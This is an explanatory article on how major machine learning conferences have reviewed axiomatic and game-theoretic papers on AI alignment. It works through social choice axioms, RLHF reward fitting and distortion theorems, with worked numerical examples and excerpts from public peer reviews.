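# How Machine Learning Conferences Have Received Axiomatic and Game-Theoretic Papers on AI Alignment

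## The papers, the conferences and how a submission is judged

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train a model, change something, and measure what happens. Since about 2016, a smaller group with a background in social choice theory and game theory has worked on the problem using definitions and proofs, and has sent its papers to the big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Theory-first papers, whose main contribution is definitions, theorems and proofs, with few or no experiments, are a minority of the submissions there.

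### What the papers study

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described as the leading AI companies' primary strategy for making language models more capable and aligning them with human values. People see two outputs that a model produced for the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every output a score, so that the scores match the choices people made. Finally they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers output *a* to output *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

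$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

RLHF methods give each output one score, whoever is judging. Conitzer and colleagues point out that these methods assume everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function, apart from noise. If the raters really disagree, fitting that function amounts to holding a vote under rules that nobody chose.

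Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and its first lesson is that the choice of rule matters a lot. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options head to head. The majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so the rule drops the narrowest, A's win over B, and B wins.

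Since no rule is obviously the right one, social choice theorists judge rules by axioms. An axiom is a property that a method of combining preferences must have, stated precisely enough to prove or disprove that a given method has it. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must place it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some admissible ranking (in RLHF, one that the reward model can express) agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return it. This axiom doesn't constrain the result for the 23 voters above, because their majority preferences form a cycle and no ranking can agree with all of them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argued that learning a reward function is largely a social choice problem and tested the standard methods against such axioms.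 Other theorists work with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. It measures how much a method can lose by using data on what people chose but not on how strongly they felt.

Game theory models people and AI systems as players, each with its own options, information and aims. In one kind of game, only the human knows the goal, so to do well the machine has to infer it from the human's actions. The people who rate an AI system's outputs can also be players, and they may exaggerate their preferences to sway the result in their favor.

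### The conferences

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a broad machine learning conference. Its *Call For Papers 2026* invites work in fields ranging from deep learning and statistics to neuroscience and the social sciences. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is slightly older and covers much the same topics. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is the youngest of the three and now takes papers from all areas of machine learning. At EC, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, computer scientists and economists present work on markets, incentives and voting. AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, both cover AI in general.

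Computer science conferences review full-length papers, typically rank level with journals or above them, and publish the final version of the work, as Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) explain in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. In most other sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article is what counts. In 2026 ICML even let authors publish accepted papers in the proceedings without attending the meeting. This kind of publication is called archival, which means that it counts as the final version and usually rules out publishing the same work elsewhere. Many workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, are non-archival. Rejected papers are also non-archival, so authors may submit them elsewhere.

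Authors may not submit the same paper to several conferences at once. NeurIPS closed its 2026 submissions on 6 May and set 24 September for decisions, so a theorist who misjudges its audience loses more than four months.

### From submission to decision

NeurIPS has published the full review file for an early axiomatic paper, *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. In it, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied which of four axioms a ranking obeys when it comes from fitting a model to comparisons in the standard way, for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. The ranking satisfies monotonicity, meaning that extra comparisons in an option's favour help it, and a version of Pareto optimality. It can violate pairwise majority consistency and separability, the requirement that if two sets of data each put *a* above *b*, the pooled data must as well. The paper was aimed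 at societal decisions rather than chatbots, but reward models use the same mathematics.

Authors begin by choosing a subject area, and an axiomatic or game-theoretic paper on alignment rarely has an obvious one. The 2026 NeurIPS list has both "Theory" and "Socio-technical aspects of AI". ICML puts game theory under theory of machine learning and safety under trustworthy machine learning. ICLR lists learning theory, and safety among "societal considerations", but has no heading for game theory or social choice. The choice can affect who oversees the paper's reviews. At NeurIPS, an area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each, and the 2026 *Main Track Handbook* says the conference tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. An area chair for theory may well know statistics or optimization but not voting rules, and one for socio-technical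 work may seldom read proofs. In 2026 NeurIPS authors also picked a contribution type, such as Theory or Negative Results, which reviewers must take into account when judging the paper.

ICML computes an affinity score for each pairing of reviewer and paper, lets reviewers bid for the papers they want, and aims to assign each reviewer five or six. Most reviewers are authors, since ICML and ICLR require nearly every submission to supply one, so the pool probably has about the same mix of specialities as the submissions. Reviewers who know social choice are therefore scarce. To qualify for ICLR 2027, a reviewer needs a paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which includes AAAI and IJCAI but not EC. A theorist who has published only at EC would have to ask the organisers for an exception. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people for its 2026 conference, so the matching is also done on a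 very large scale. NeurIPS relies on reviewers who feel unqualified for a paper to say so, and asks them to tell the area chair right away.

A NeurIPS reviewer scores quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall mark from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and states a confidence from 1 to 5. ICML uses nearly the same form. On both, a confidence of 3 ("fairly confident") or lower means, among other things, that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics, and a 1 covers papers outside the reviewer's area. The main text is limited to eight or nine pages, so long proofs go into an appendix. Reviewers need not read the appendix at ICLR or the supplementary material at NeurIPS. A theory-first paper can therefore have most of its evidence in pages that reviewers may skip, while the appendix of an experimental paper tends to hold extra detail.

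Reviewers also differ in how they combine several criteria into one verdict. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021) say in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that it is common for a handful of reviewers to reject a highly novel paper because they value extensive experiments far more than novelty, even though the community as a whole would have welcomed it. They present this as a familiar experience, not a measurement.

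The four reviews that NeurIPS (2020) posted for the axioms paper are uneven in the same way. Reviewer 1 "only glanced" through the appendix proofs but asked why one of them used fractional counts. Reviewer 2 skimmed them. Reviewer 3 answered the question about correctness with "Yes" and remarked in passing that the work was not closely related to the NeurIPS community. Reviewer 4 went through the definitions and theorem statements one by one and gave the paper a 4, a vote to reject on the ten-point scale then in use.

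The authors then replied to the reviews in a rebuttal, the *Author Response*, before the decision. Reviewer 4, who evidently knew the statistics of choice well, had noticed that the paper's conditions for the fitted scores to exist and be unique went back to Ford in 1957. The authors conceded that they had rediscovered these conditions, traced them further back to Zermelo in 1928, and said they had never counted them as a contribution. The other dispute was a misunderstanding between fields over the paper's description of monotonicity as a "participation incentive". Reviewer 4 objected that if a game involves more luck than the rating model assumes, a player rated 2000 loses rating points on average by playing someone rated 100. The authors answered that in this example the options are the players, deciding whether to compete, whereas they had meant voters deciding whether to report more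 comparisons. Monotonicity guarantees that reporting more comparisons moves the result towards the voter's own opinion. Reviewer 4 cited both answers and raised the mark to 6.

Authors now have more room for such explanations. NeurIPS lets them reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair, who later confer without them. NeurIPS does not allow revised papers during this time, but ICLR does and grants an extra page for revisions.

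The area chair ends the process by writing a meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and gives reasons for the recommendation. The one that NeurIPS posted for the axioms paper is two sentences long. In it, the area chair says that the authors had adequately addressed the major concerns, without naming any, and urges them to take the reviewers' points into account. NeurIPS required more of area chairs in 2026. It had them write a first meta-review before the rebuttal, listing what could still change the outcome, and told them to correct for bias because "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". It also told them to go by the quality of a review and not by the reviewer's confidence score, which may reflect personality. That is sensible, but a low confidence score is also the form's only explicit sign that a reviewer was out of their field, so an area chair who ignores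 the score has to work this out from the text of the review.

Area chairs settle their recommendations with a senior area chair, and the programme chairs finalise them. It is hard to know how far these decisions depart from the average review score. ICML tells authors that the text of the reviews matters and that the average does not determine the decision. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, measured how well a paper's mean score predicted the decision at ICLR. Decisions had generally become less predictable as the conference grew, but in 2025, with 11,672 submissions and 823 area chairs (about 14 papers each), they were more predictable than the trend implied. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that overloaded area chairs relied more on the scores. If they are right, a low score from a reviewer outside the field now hurts a paper's chances more than it used to, because the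 average weights every score equally.

### Which reviews the public can read

NeurIPS put the reviews of papers accepted up to 2020 on its proceedings site. Later ones are on OpenReview, the website all three conferences now use for reviewing. When NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors have two weeks to opt in to making it public. ICML first released reviews of accepted papers in 2025, giving rejected authors the same choice, and in 2026 it added the version of each paper that the reviewers had read. The reviews of Conitzer and colleagues' ICML 2024 paper are therefore not public, but those of Ge and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 paper are. ICLR makes everything public, including rejected and withdrawn submissions, and adds the authors' names after the decision. For AAAI, Yang and colleagues could gather only accepted papers and other details from public web pages.

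Outside ICLR, the public reviews are overwhelmingly of accepted papers. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions, 3,260 acceptances and only 162 rejected papers on the public record. About 95% of the papers with public reviews were therefore accepted ones, though the conference accepted only 27% of submissions. These reviews are good evidence of what reviewers say to theorists and how theorists answer, but poor evidence of how often an objection leads to rejection, because nearly every objection in them was made to a paper that was accepted anyway. The few public rejections may also be unrepresentative, since their authors chose to publish them, perhaps because they thought the reviews unfair.

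Even an accepted paper's review record can mislead. It starts with the conference that accepted the paper, so it may not show reviews from earlier rejections. Reviewers also change scores during discussion, and on OpenReview the new version of an ICLR review replaces the old one. The change from 4 to 6 on the axioms paper is visible only because Reviewer 4 mentioned it.

ICLR is the best corrective to looking only at accepted papers, because it publishes rejected ones too. However, someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers during the 2026 round, and ICLR described the disruption as significant, so the discussions from that year need careful reading. ICLR may also miss some papers, since 28.4% of authors in the survey by Rao and colleagues said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. More than half of those who gave a reason feared that later reviewers would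 hold a visible rejection against the paper.

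## What an axiomatic result proves and what an experiment could add

Suppose five people judge three answers from a chatbot. Three of them rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and two rank *b* over *c* over *a*. All five people compare every pair:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 3 to 2 |
| *a* against *c* | 3 to 2 |
| *b* against *c* | 5 to 0 |

Answer *a* wins 6 comparisons, *b* wins 7 and *c* wins 2. A majority prefers *a* to each of the others, so pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*. However, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 15 comparisons puts *b* first.

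With the best-fitting scores, the model predicts each option's actual number of wins. So when every pair comes up equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest score. With *c* fixed at 0, the scores are about 1.24 for *a* and 1.55 for *b*. The model then predicts that 42% of people would choose *a* over *b*, although 60% did. The 5–0 win over *c* lifts *b* above *a*, even though it is no evidence about how *a* and *b* compare. Ge and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that if a reward model can give any option any score, the fit ranks options as the Borda count does. Here the Borda points for *a*, *b* and *c* are 6, 7 and 2, the same as their wins.

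*b* may be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last and two people in five rank *a* last. A reviewer can accept every step of the calculation and still doubt that the axiom is worth satisfying, and an experiment wouldn't settle that doubt.

### The theorem of Ge and colleagues

Real reward models have to score outputs that nobody has compared, so they compute the score from features of the output. Ge and colleagues represent each option (a prompt with a response) as a list of numbers, its feature vector $x$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training chooses the weights $\theta$:

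$$r_\theta(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_d x_d$$

This is simpler than a full language model, but it matches one way of viewing a reward model, in which a network turns text into features and a last layer computes their weighted sum. If developers freeze the network, they only have to learn the last layer's weights. Each person in the theory also ranks the options using a set of weights, which the developers don't know.

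A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three options described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. The reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it cannot produce four of the six possible rankings.

To choose the weights, training minimises a total penalty, or loss:

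$$L(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big)$$

Here $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the reward for *b* rises above the reward for *a*. Setting $\ell(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ gives the Bradley–Terry fit. Ge and colleagues prove that this loss, like essentially every other convex loss that developers might use, violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The Pareto failure is the surprising one, because every standard voting rule satisfies Pareto optimality, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit when scores are unrestricted.

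The proof builds a counterexample small enough to work through with numbers. For example, *a* could be at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). Two thirds of the people have weights (1, 1), which gives *a* 3 points, *b* 2 and *c* 0. The other third have weights (−1, 0) and rank the three in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when *b* scores halfway between *a* and *c*, and a linear reward can place it there only by ignoring the second feature. The fitted weights are about (0.47, 0).

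We add a near-copy of each option, shifted by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$: *a′* at (2 − ε, 1), *b′* at (1 − ε, 1) and *c′* at (−ε, 2ε). Both groups prefer *c′* to *c*, each by ε. The copies barely change the fitted weights, so *c′* scores about −0.47ε, below *c*'s score of 0, and the reward reverses a unanimous preference. It also fails pairwise majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward could have produced that ranking.

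Nasipuri and colleagues noticed that the published proof contains an incorrect value of $\theta$, apparently in a footnote. The theorem still holds when the value is corrected. The published version places *c′* a little lower than it is here, so people with weights (1, 1) would prefer *c*. A reviewer would have had to redo the footnote's arithmetic to catch the error.

Ge and colleagues next looked for a method that satisfies both axioms. A loss that counts only which option the majority prefers in each pair satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule using only this information can guarantee Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so when no linear reward fits all the majorities, it may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

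Ge and colleagues' own rule starts from the Copeland score, the number of other options that an option beats by majority. The rule considers only options that some linear reward can put first without reversing any unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills each later place in the same way. Checking whether an option is eligible is a small optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The rule satisfies both axioms and two more: an option that a majority ranks first comes first, and moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. It violates separability, the axiom about pooled data.

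### What the proof leaves open

Ge and colleagues write that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods. One counterexample was enough to show that standard training can reverse a unanimous preference. They also proved that a linear rule can avoid this for every possible group of voters with linear preferences. An experiment could not have established that guarantee, because a rule that behaved well on a thousand datasets might fail on the next.

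The theorem doesn't show how often the failure occurs or how much harm it does. In the counterexample the harm is tiny, because nobody prefers *c′* to *c* by more than ε, and both options score far below *a*, which a language model trained on this reward would favour anyway. Worse cases may exist, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

An experiment could measure how often a fitted reward reverses majority or unanimous preferences, and how much harm the reversals do. To count the reversals, researchers need to fit a reward to comparisons in which several people judged the same pairs. Measuring the harm would cost much more, because they would have to train language models on rewards from different rules and ask people which outputs they prefer.

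The assumption that everyone submits a complete ranking strengthens the paper's negative result, since the standard loss fails even with all that information. But it is a problem for the proposed rule, because real raters judge only a few pairs each. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous preferences from samples, but a sample can't prove that a preference is unanimous, because anyone left out of it might disagree.

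### How often the axioms fail in real data

Nasipuri and colleagues have run the less demanding of the two experiments. They used the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. They drew 500 of these groups at a time, turned the 2,000 statements into vectors of 768 features, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. On average, the fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

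They compared this with their own method, which adds an adjustable bonus to each statement's linear reward. The total scores then respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The method keeps the bonuses small and penalises the linear reward for the pairs it gets wrong. Developers would then discard the bonuses and use only the linear reward, which reversed 0.44% of unanimous and 1.72% of other majority preferences. A linear reward could therefore get nearly all of these pairs right, so most of the Bradley–Terry reversals came from the fitting method rather than poor features.

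These figures are the best available estimate of how often the failure happens, but they have limits. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they had used for fitting. With at most 3,000 pairs and 768 adjustable weights, a method can do well partly by memorising, and might do worse on new statements. Many of the majorities were presumably 3 to 2, so one person changing their mind would flip them. Nobody trained a language model on either reward, so the harm is still unmeasured.

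In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates such basic axioms. They answer that developers usually have at most one person label each pair, so every comparison in the data has a result of 1–0. If each pair appears once, an option's number of wins equals its Copeland score, so a fit that ranks options by wins also follows the majorities. They prove that, under this condition, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any option that beats all the others.

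The proof is about majorities among the labels, which can differ from majorities among people. If one of the five voters, drawn at random each time, labels each pair, answer *a* beats *b* with probability 0.6 and beats *c* with probability 0.6, so it comes first 36% of the time. Answer *b* comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The fit agrees with the labels whenever there is no cycle, but it usually fails to rank *a* first, even though a majority of the five prefer it to each alternative. Counting labels per pair in real datasets would show how often the condition of Xiao and colleagues holds, but not whether the resulting reward reflects what most users want.

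When several people label a pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single majority label before fitting the reward model. In the five-voter example, this puts *a* first. The method is close to the majority-based loss that Ge and colleagues studied, but Xiao and colleagues can get better results from it because their reward model can give any score to any output. With linear rewards, Ge and colleagues' proof still applies, so the method can reverse unanimous preferences.

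Xiao and colleagues also cite a result that makes pairwise majority consistency look less important. With as few as three labellers, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The axiom applies only when there is no cycle, so it would rarely apply to a large set of responses. For such sets, counting reversed pairs, as Nasipuri and colleagues did, is more informative than checking whether the axiom holds.

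### How much RLHF can cost users

An axiom does not distinguish a trivial reversal from a disastrous one, but distortion measures the size of the loss. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each output and chooses between two outputs by their own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β controls how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user who gets utility 1 from one output and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

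Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 10% of users get utility 1 from output *a* and nothing from any other output, while the remaining 90% get about 0.04 from every output except *a*. The minority nearly always votes for *a*. The majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, because it hardly cares, and the two effects cancel so that every comparison ends at about 50–50. The data then contain no sign that *a* is special, although its average utility is 0.10 and that of the others is 0.04. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

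$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible outputs. This is about 2.5 at β = 5. One existing method reaches the bound. Nash Learning from Human Feedback does without scores and looks for a model whose outputs no permitted rival would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

RLHF can do far worse, because developers penalise the model for drifting from the pre-trained model, known as the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three outputs, which can again be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that β = 5 and that 97% of users get utility 1 from *c*, 0.2 from *a* and 0 from *b*, while 3% get 1 from *b* and 0 from the rest. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve *c*. Both *a* and *b* almost always lose to *c*, but *b* loses slightly less often because the 3% strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher reward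 than *a*. If the reference policy almost never produces *c*, the trained model can effectively produce only *a* or *b*, and it produces *b*. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas *a* would have given 0.19. At β = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and the loss is about 500-fold. In general, the worst-case loss grows exponentially with β.

The example works only if the outputs that people compared (mostly *c*) differ a lot from those that the reference policy produces (almost never *c*). Gölz and colleagues pointed this out and left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, answered the question in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which caps how extreme a reward can be. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as βB, where B bounds the logarithm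 of the ratio between the two distributions. With no mismatch, distortion is at worst proportional to β, and no method can guarantee better than this by more than a constant factor.

The alarming result and the reassuring one are both correct. The second theorem put the first in proportion better than a single experiment could have, and it identified what to measure. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ. "Usually" goes beyond the mathematics, since it depends on how large the mismatch is in practice. In the textbook procedure, which Xiao and colleagues describe, the model to be trained also generates the answers that people compare, so the two distributions match. They can differ if developers reuse comparisons of another model's outputs. Someone with access to a developer's data could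 check whether they do, and could also estimate β, without training anything.

Gölz and colleagues also discuss Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues prove that an uneven choice of pairs can make the distortion arbitrarily large. Whether it does so on the real leaderboard is an open empirical question.

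### Whether better models or better data would help

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that using a larger model than the linear rewards Ge and colleagues studied doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. Standard training can still violate it when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks, including transformers of a fixed design. An experiment with one network could have found violations or missed them, but it couldn't have covered every width.

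They also changed the voters from raters to principles that guide the comparisons, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A handful of principles will all favor the same answer in a pair far more often than a large crowd of raters will, so violating Pareto optimality has a more practical meaning: an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward.

They explain the failure in terms of a limited "budget" in training. When voters disagree, large reward differences along the disputed directions increase the loss, which in effect limits the overall size of the weights. Within that limit, training puts weight where it reduces the loss most, on comparisons that are common or between options with very different features. In the counterexample above, *c* and *c′* differ by a tiny amount, so ranking that pair correctly reduces the loss by almost nothing.

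If this is the cause, changing the data should help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it does for linear rewards in an idealised setting, where the differences between compared options are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length. Each voter's loss then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own weights. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, turning the weights towards that preference without changing their size would bring them closer in angle to every voter's weights. This would lower every voter's loss, so the original weights can't have been optimal.

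Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of the votes follow one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would make it follow the second entirely. A compromise between the two may be better.

The positive result became narrower after acceptance. According to the abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* on the ICLR site, data covering the feature space uniformly "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". The November 2026 revision claims only Pareto optimality and adds the condition on length. It also includes a new counterexample in which directions are uniform but lengths vary, and Pareto optimality fails. GPT-6 helped to complete the proof of this counterexample.

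Developers can easily make all feature differences the same length by rescaling each one before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance in the feature differences of real datasets but give no measurements. They also leave open how many comparisons a developer would need for the guarantee for perfectly uniform data to carry over to a finite sample.

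## Objections that the work does not belong at a machine learning conference

Ge and colleagues' theorem concerns how developers train language models, so its relevance to machine learning is clear to any reviewer. Ariel Procaccia, one of its authors, had for years been submitting papers about voting itself to NeurIPS. Reviewers who liked the results often doubted that those papers belonged at the conference.

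### A voting paper with no learning in it

The abstract of *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) mentions neither AI nor learning. The paper studies the trade-off between how much voters report, counted in bits per voter, and how good the outcome is, measured by distortion. In one of its voting rules, each voter names a few favourite options and places the value of each in one of several ranges. Longer lists and finer ranges reduce the distortion but require more bits. If voters report in a fixed, non-random way and send fewer bits than it takes to name a single favourite, the distortion has no upper limit.

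Reviewer 2 found the paper original and well written, but named "lack of relevance to NeurIPS" as the biggest concern. The reviewer wrote that NeurIPS papers typically address the dynamics of learning, and that the paper's topic would interest only a small community within AI. NeurIPS published comments from two other reviewers, one of whom called the paper a clear accept, while the other mostly wanted a more readable introduction.

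The authors answered with a list of earlier NeurIPS papers on voting that involve no learning. Reviewer 2 then raised the score "without considering relevance" but did not withdraw the objection.

In the meta-review, the area chair reported unanimous support along with concerns about fit, and judged the paper clearly relevant to AI. That standard is easier to meet than Reviewer 2's, since plenty of AI research involves no learning. The area chair encouraged the authors to draw explicit connections to AI and machine learning, perhaps in the introduction. The abstract does not draw these connections, though the rest of the paper may.

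### The argument from precedent

Reviewer 2 objected partly on the grounds that NeurIPS doesn't publish this kind of work, which anyone can check against the proceedings. If the conference has already accepted papers on voting without learning, a new paper's subject alone can't put it out of scope, and holding it to a stricter rule than its predecessors would be unfair.

A list of accepted papers is a limited reply to the objection that NeurIPS shouldn't publish this kind of work. The list leaves out rejected papers, so the acceptances could be rare exceptions. Acceptance also doesn't show that reviewers were satisfied with a paper's fit. Four papers on the list have public reviews, and at least one reviewer was dissatisfied with the fit of three of them.

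In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014), Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia designed voting rules by minimising the expected loss under a statistical model of the votes. One of the paper's three reviewers thought the results were of high quality but wrote that the audience of NIPS (now NeurIPS) was more interested in "learning dynamics". The authors replied that the call for papers had stressed that the conference was interdisciplinary. The organisers chose the paper for a talk, which Xia gave in Oral Session 10. Five years later, Reviewer 2 of another paper made the same complaint in nearly the same words.

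*Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015), by Procaccia and Shah, studies elections in which every voter approves exactly *k* options. Several of its five reviewers asked who would want to run such an election. Procaccia and Shah pointed to an online game whose players vote on designs for RNA molecules, and to cities such as Chicago and New York that let residents vote on parts of the budget. Reviewer 1 answered that city budgets did not seem relevant to the NIPS audience and that people at AAAI or IJCAI would appreciate the paper much more, but still favoured acceptance.

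In *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018) asked how many representatives a population should have if each group of voters picks one and the representatives then vote on a question with a right answer. According to the NeurIPS reviews, the submitted abstract presented this as a problem about ensembles of classifiers, which are sets of models that decide by vote. Reviewer 3 noted that the paper did not mention machine learning again after the abstract and that its reference list suggested a social choice venue. The reviewer recommended rejection, citing the paper's scope, thin experiments and confusing notation, but later raised the score. Reviewer 1 called it a nonstandard paper for the conference and would have argued for it more strongly if told to ignore how well it fit the field.

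No reviewer questioned whether *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino, Procaccia and colleagues, 2014) belonged at a machine learning conference. The paper proves that a team of different programs voting on each decision converges, under certain assumptions, to perfect play as the team grows, while a team of identical copies keeps making mistakes. It then tests such teams at Go. The reviewers argued about what the paper added to earlier work by Marcolino and whether the theorem's assumptions held in Go. One called the results "significant and relevant".

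A sceptical reviewer who looked up these precedents would have found reasons to stay sceptical. All four papers have some tie to statistics or AI that the 2019 abstract lacks. The group of authors is also small. Procaccia and Nisarg Shah, who both co-wrote the 2019 paper, co-wrote two of the four, and Xia co-wrote the other two. The list is good evidence that NeurIPS would take papers on voting, but it also somewhat supports Reviewer 2's remark about a small community.

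### The reviews of the 2020 axioms paper

A year later NeurIPS accepted a paper in which Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia tested whether the standard way of fitting a ranking to comparisons satisfies four axioms. The four reviews contain about 22 separate criticisms, questions and requests, counting a point once if the same reviewer repeats it. Sixteen are technical (including complaints about figures and wording), three concern novelty or earlier work, two concern evidence, and one concerns whether the paper fits the conference. Someone else might split or merge a few of these, but most would still be technical.

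Reviewer 3 made the comment on fit in a single sentence, calling the work "not that closely related to the NeurIPS community", and immediately added that they liked it. Reviewer 3 also made two of the three comments on novelty, saying that the analysis followed a standard pattern and that others had already proposed judging statistical methods by axioms. Reviewer 4 made the third, about Ford's 1957 conditions.

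Both reviewers who commented on evidence asked how often the axioms fail. Reviewer 1 asked what percentage of datasets violate them, "experimentally or theoretically". Reviewer 2 asked whether data generated by one of the fitted models would be likely to violate them, and added that publication should not depend on the answer.

NeurIPS limited author replies to one page that year, and the reply for the axioms paper dealt almost entirely with technical points. Reviewer 1 had complained, for example, that two theorems covered only three options, and the reply explained that the counterexamples extend easily to more. Reviewer 2 had wondered whether any method satisfies all four axioms. The reply said that none does, because separability and pairwise majority consistency are incompatible. Every separable method is a variant of counting each option's wins minus its losses, and that count can go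 against the majority, as it does for the five voters who ranked three chatbot answers.

They also partly answered Reviewer 2 on evidence, saying that violations of majority consistency are very unlikely if people choose as the model assumes. People may not choose that way, so the percentage Reviewer 1 asked for remained unknown. Six years later, Nasipuri and colleagues published figures of that kind, counts of reversed preferences.

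The authors didn't respond to the remark about fit. They had only one page and the reviewer already supported the paper, so this was probably the right choice. Reviewer 3 continued to lean towards acceptance. Reviewer 4 raised their score from 4 to 6 for reasons unrelated to fit.

### A harder reception in the same year

The objection could still be more than a passing remark in 2020, as another axiomatic paper at the same conference, with two of the same authors, shows. In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) asked how many steps it takes to justify an election result from axioms, without appealing to the voting rule itself. For the Borda count with *m* options, they proved that a number of steps proportional to *m*² is always enough, and that the same axioms don't in general allow much shorter justifications.

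Three of the four reviewers discussed whether the paper suited NeurIPS. Reviewer 1 was unsure and asked the authors to justify their choice of venue. Reviewer 3 wasn't sure that the community would appreciate a paper from "an area newly added to NeurIPS", although the conference had been publishing papers on voting for years. Reviewer 4 agreed that the topic was unusual for the conference but thought the authors had made a convincing case for it, mainly because machine learning researchers also aggregate preferences when they combine the outputs of several models.

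Reviewer 1 also struggled with the proofs and attributed this to a lack of knowledge of the area. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still had "very little confidence" but raised the score to a marginal accept. Reviewer 4 clearly knew the area, proposing a new axiom for approval voting and sketching how the authors could use it. A paper far from most reviewers' own work may get either kind of reviewer.

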